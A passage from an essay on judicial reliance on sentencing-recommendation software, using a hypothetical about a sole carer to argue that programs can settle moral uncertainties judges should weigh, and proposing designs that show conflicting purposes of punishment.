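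Cox explains more precisely what can go wrong. Suppose a judge is 90 percent sure that an offence deserves 36 months and thinks that, if so, 30 would be slightly too lenient. But the defendant is the only carer of a small child, and the judge sees a 10 percent chance that any sentence over 30 months would be a grave injustice. The judge might reasonably choose 30. A program built on the more likely view will recommend 36. If the judge adopts 36 because the program recommended it, the program's designers have decided a moral question that the judge had good reason to leave open.

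That would be too much reliance, even though nobody can say that 36 months was wrong. This description is better than "determinative factor" because it identifies what the judge failed to do. But it would be hard to enforce, since a judge who had weighed the child's interests and still chosen 36 months might write the same reasons.

The program's design could reduce the danger. It could show which sentences different purposes of punishment would support, and where those purposes conflict, instead of recommending 36 months. The judge would then have to choose, with no single number to copy. A judge could still pick an option without much thought, and the designers would still have chosen which purposes to include.

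Leaving each judge free to resolve these doubts can also lead to unequal sentences for similar defendants, because two equally conscientious judges may have different degrees of confidence in the same theories. Legislatures adopt sentencing guidelines partly to prevent this, so they have already chosen a fairly broad scope for human judges. A program that applies binding guidelines takes little of the decision from the judge when those guidelines leave only a narrow range, but the same program could take over most of the decision where the law requires the judge to consider the whole person.
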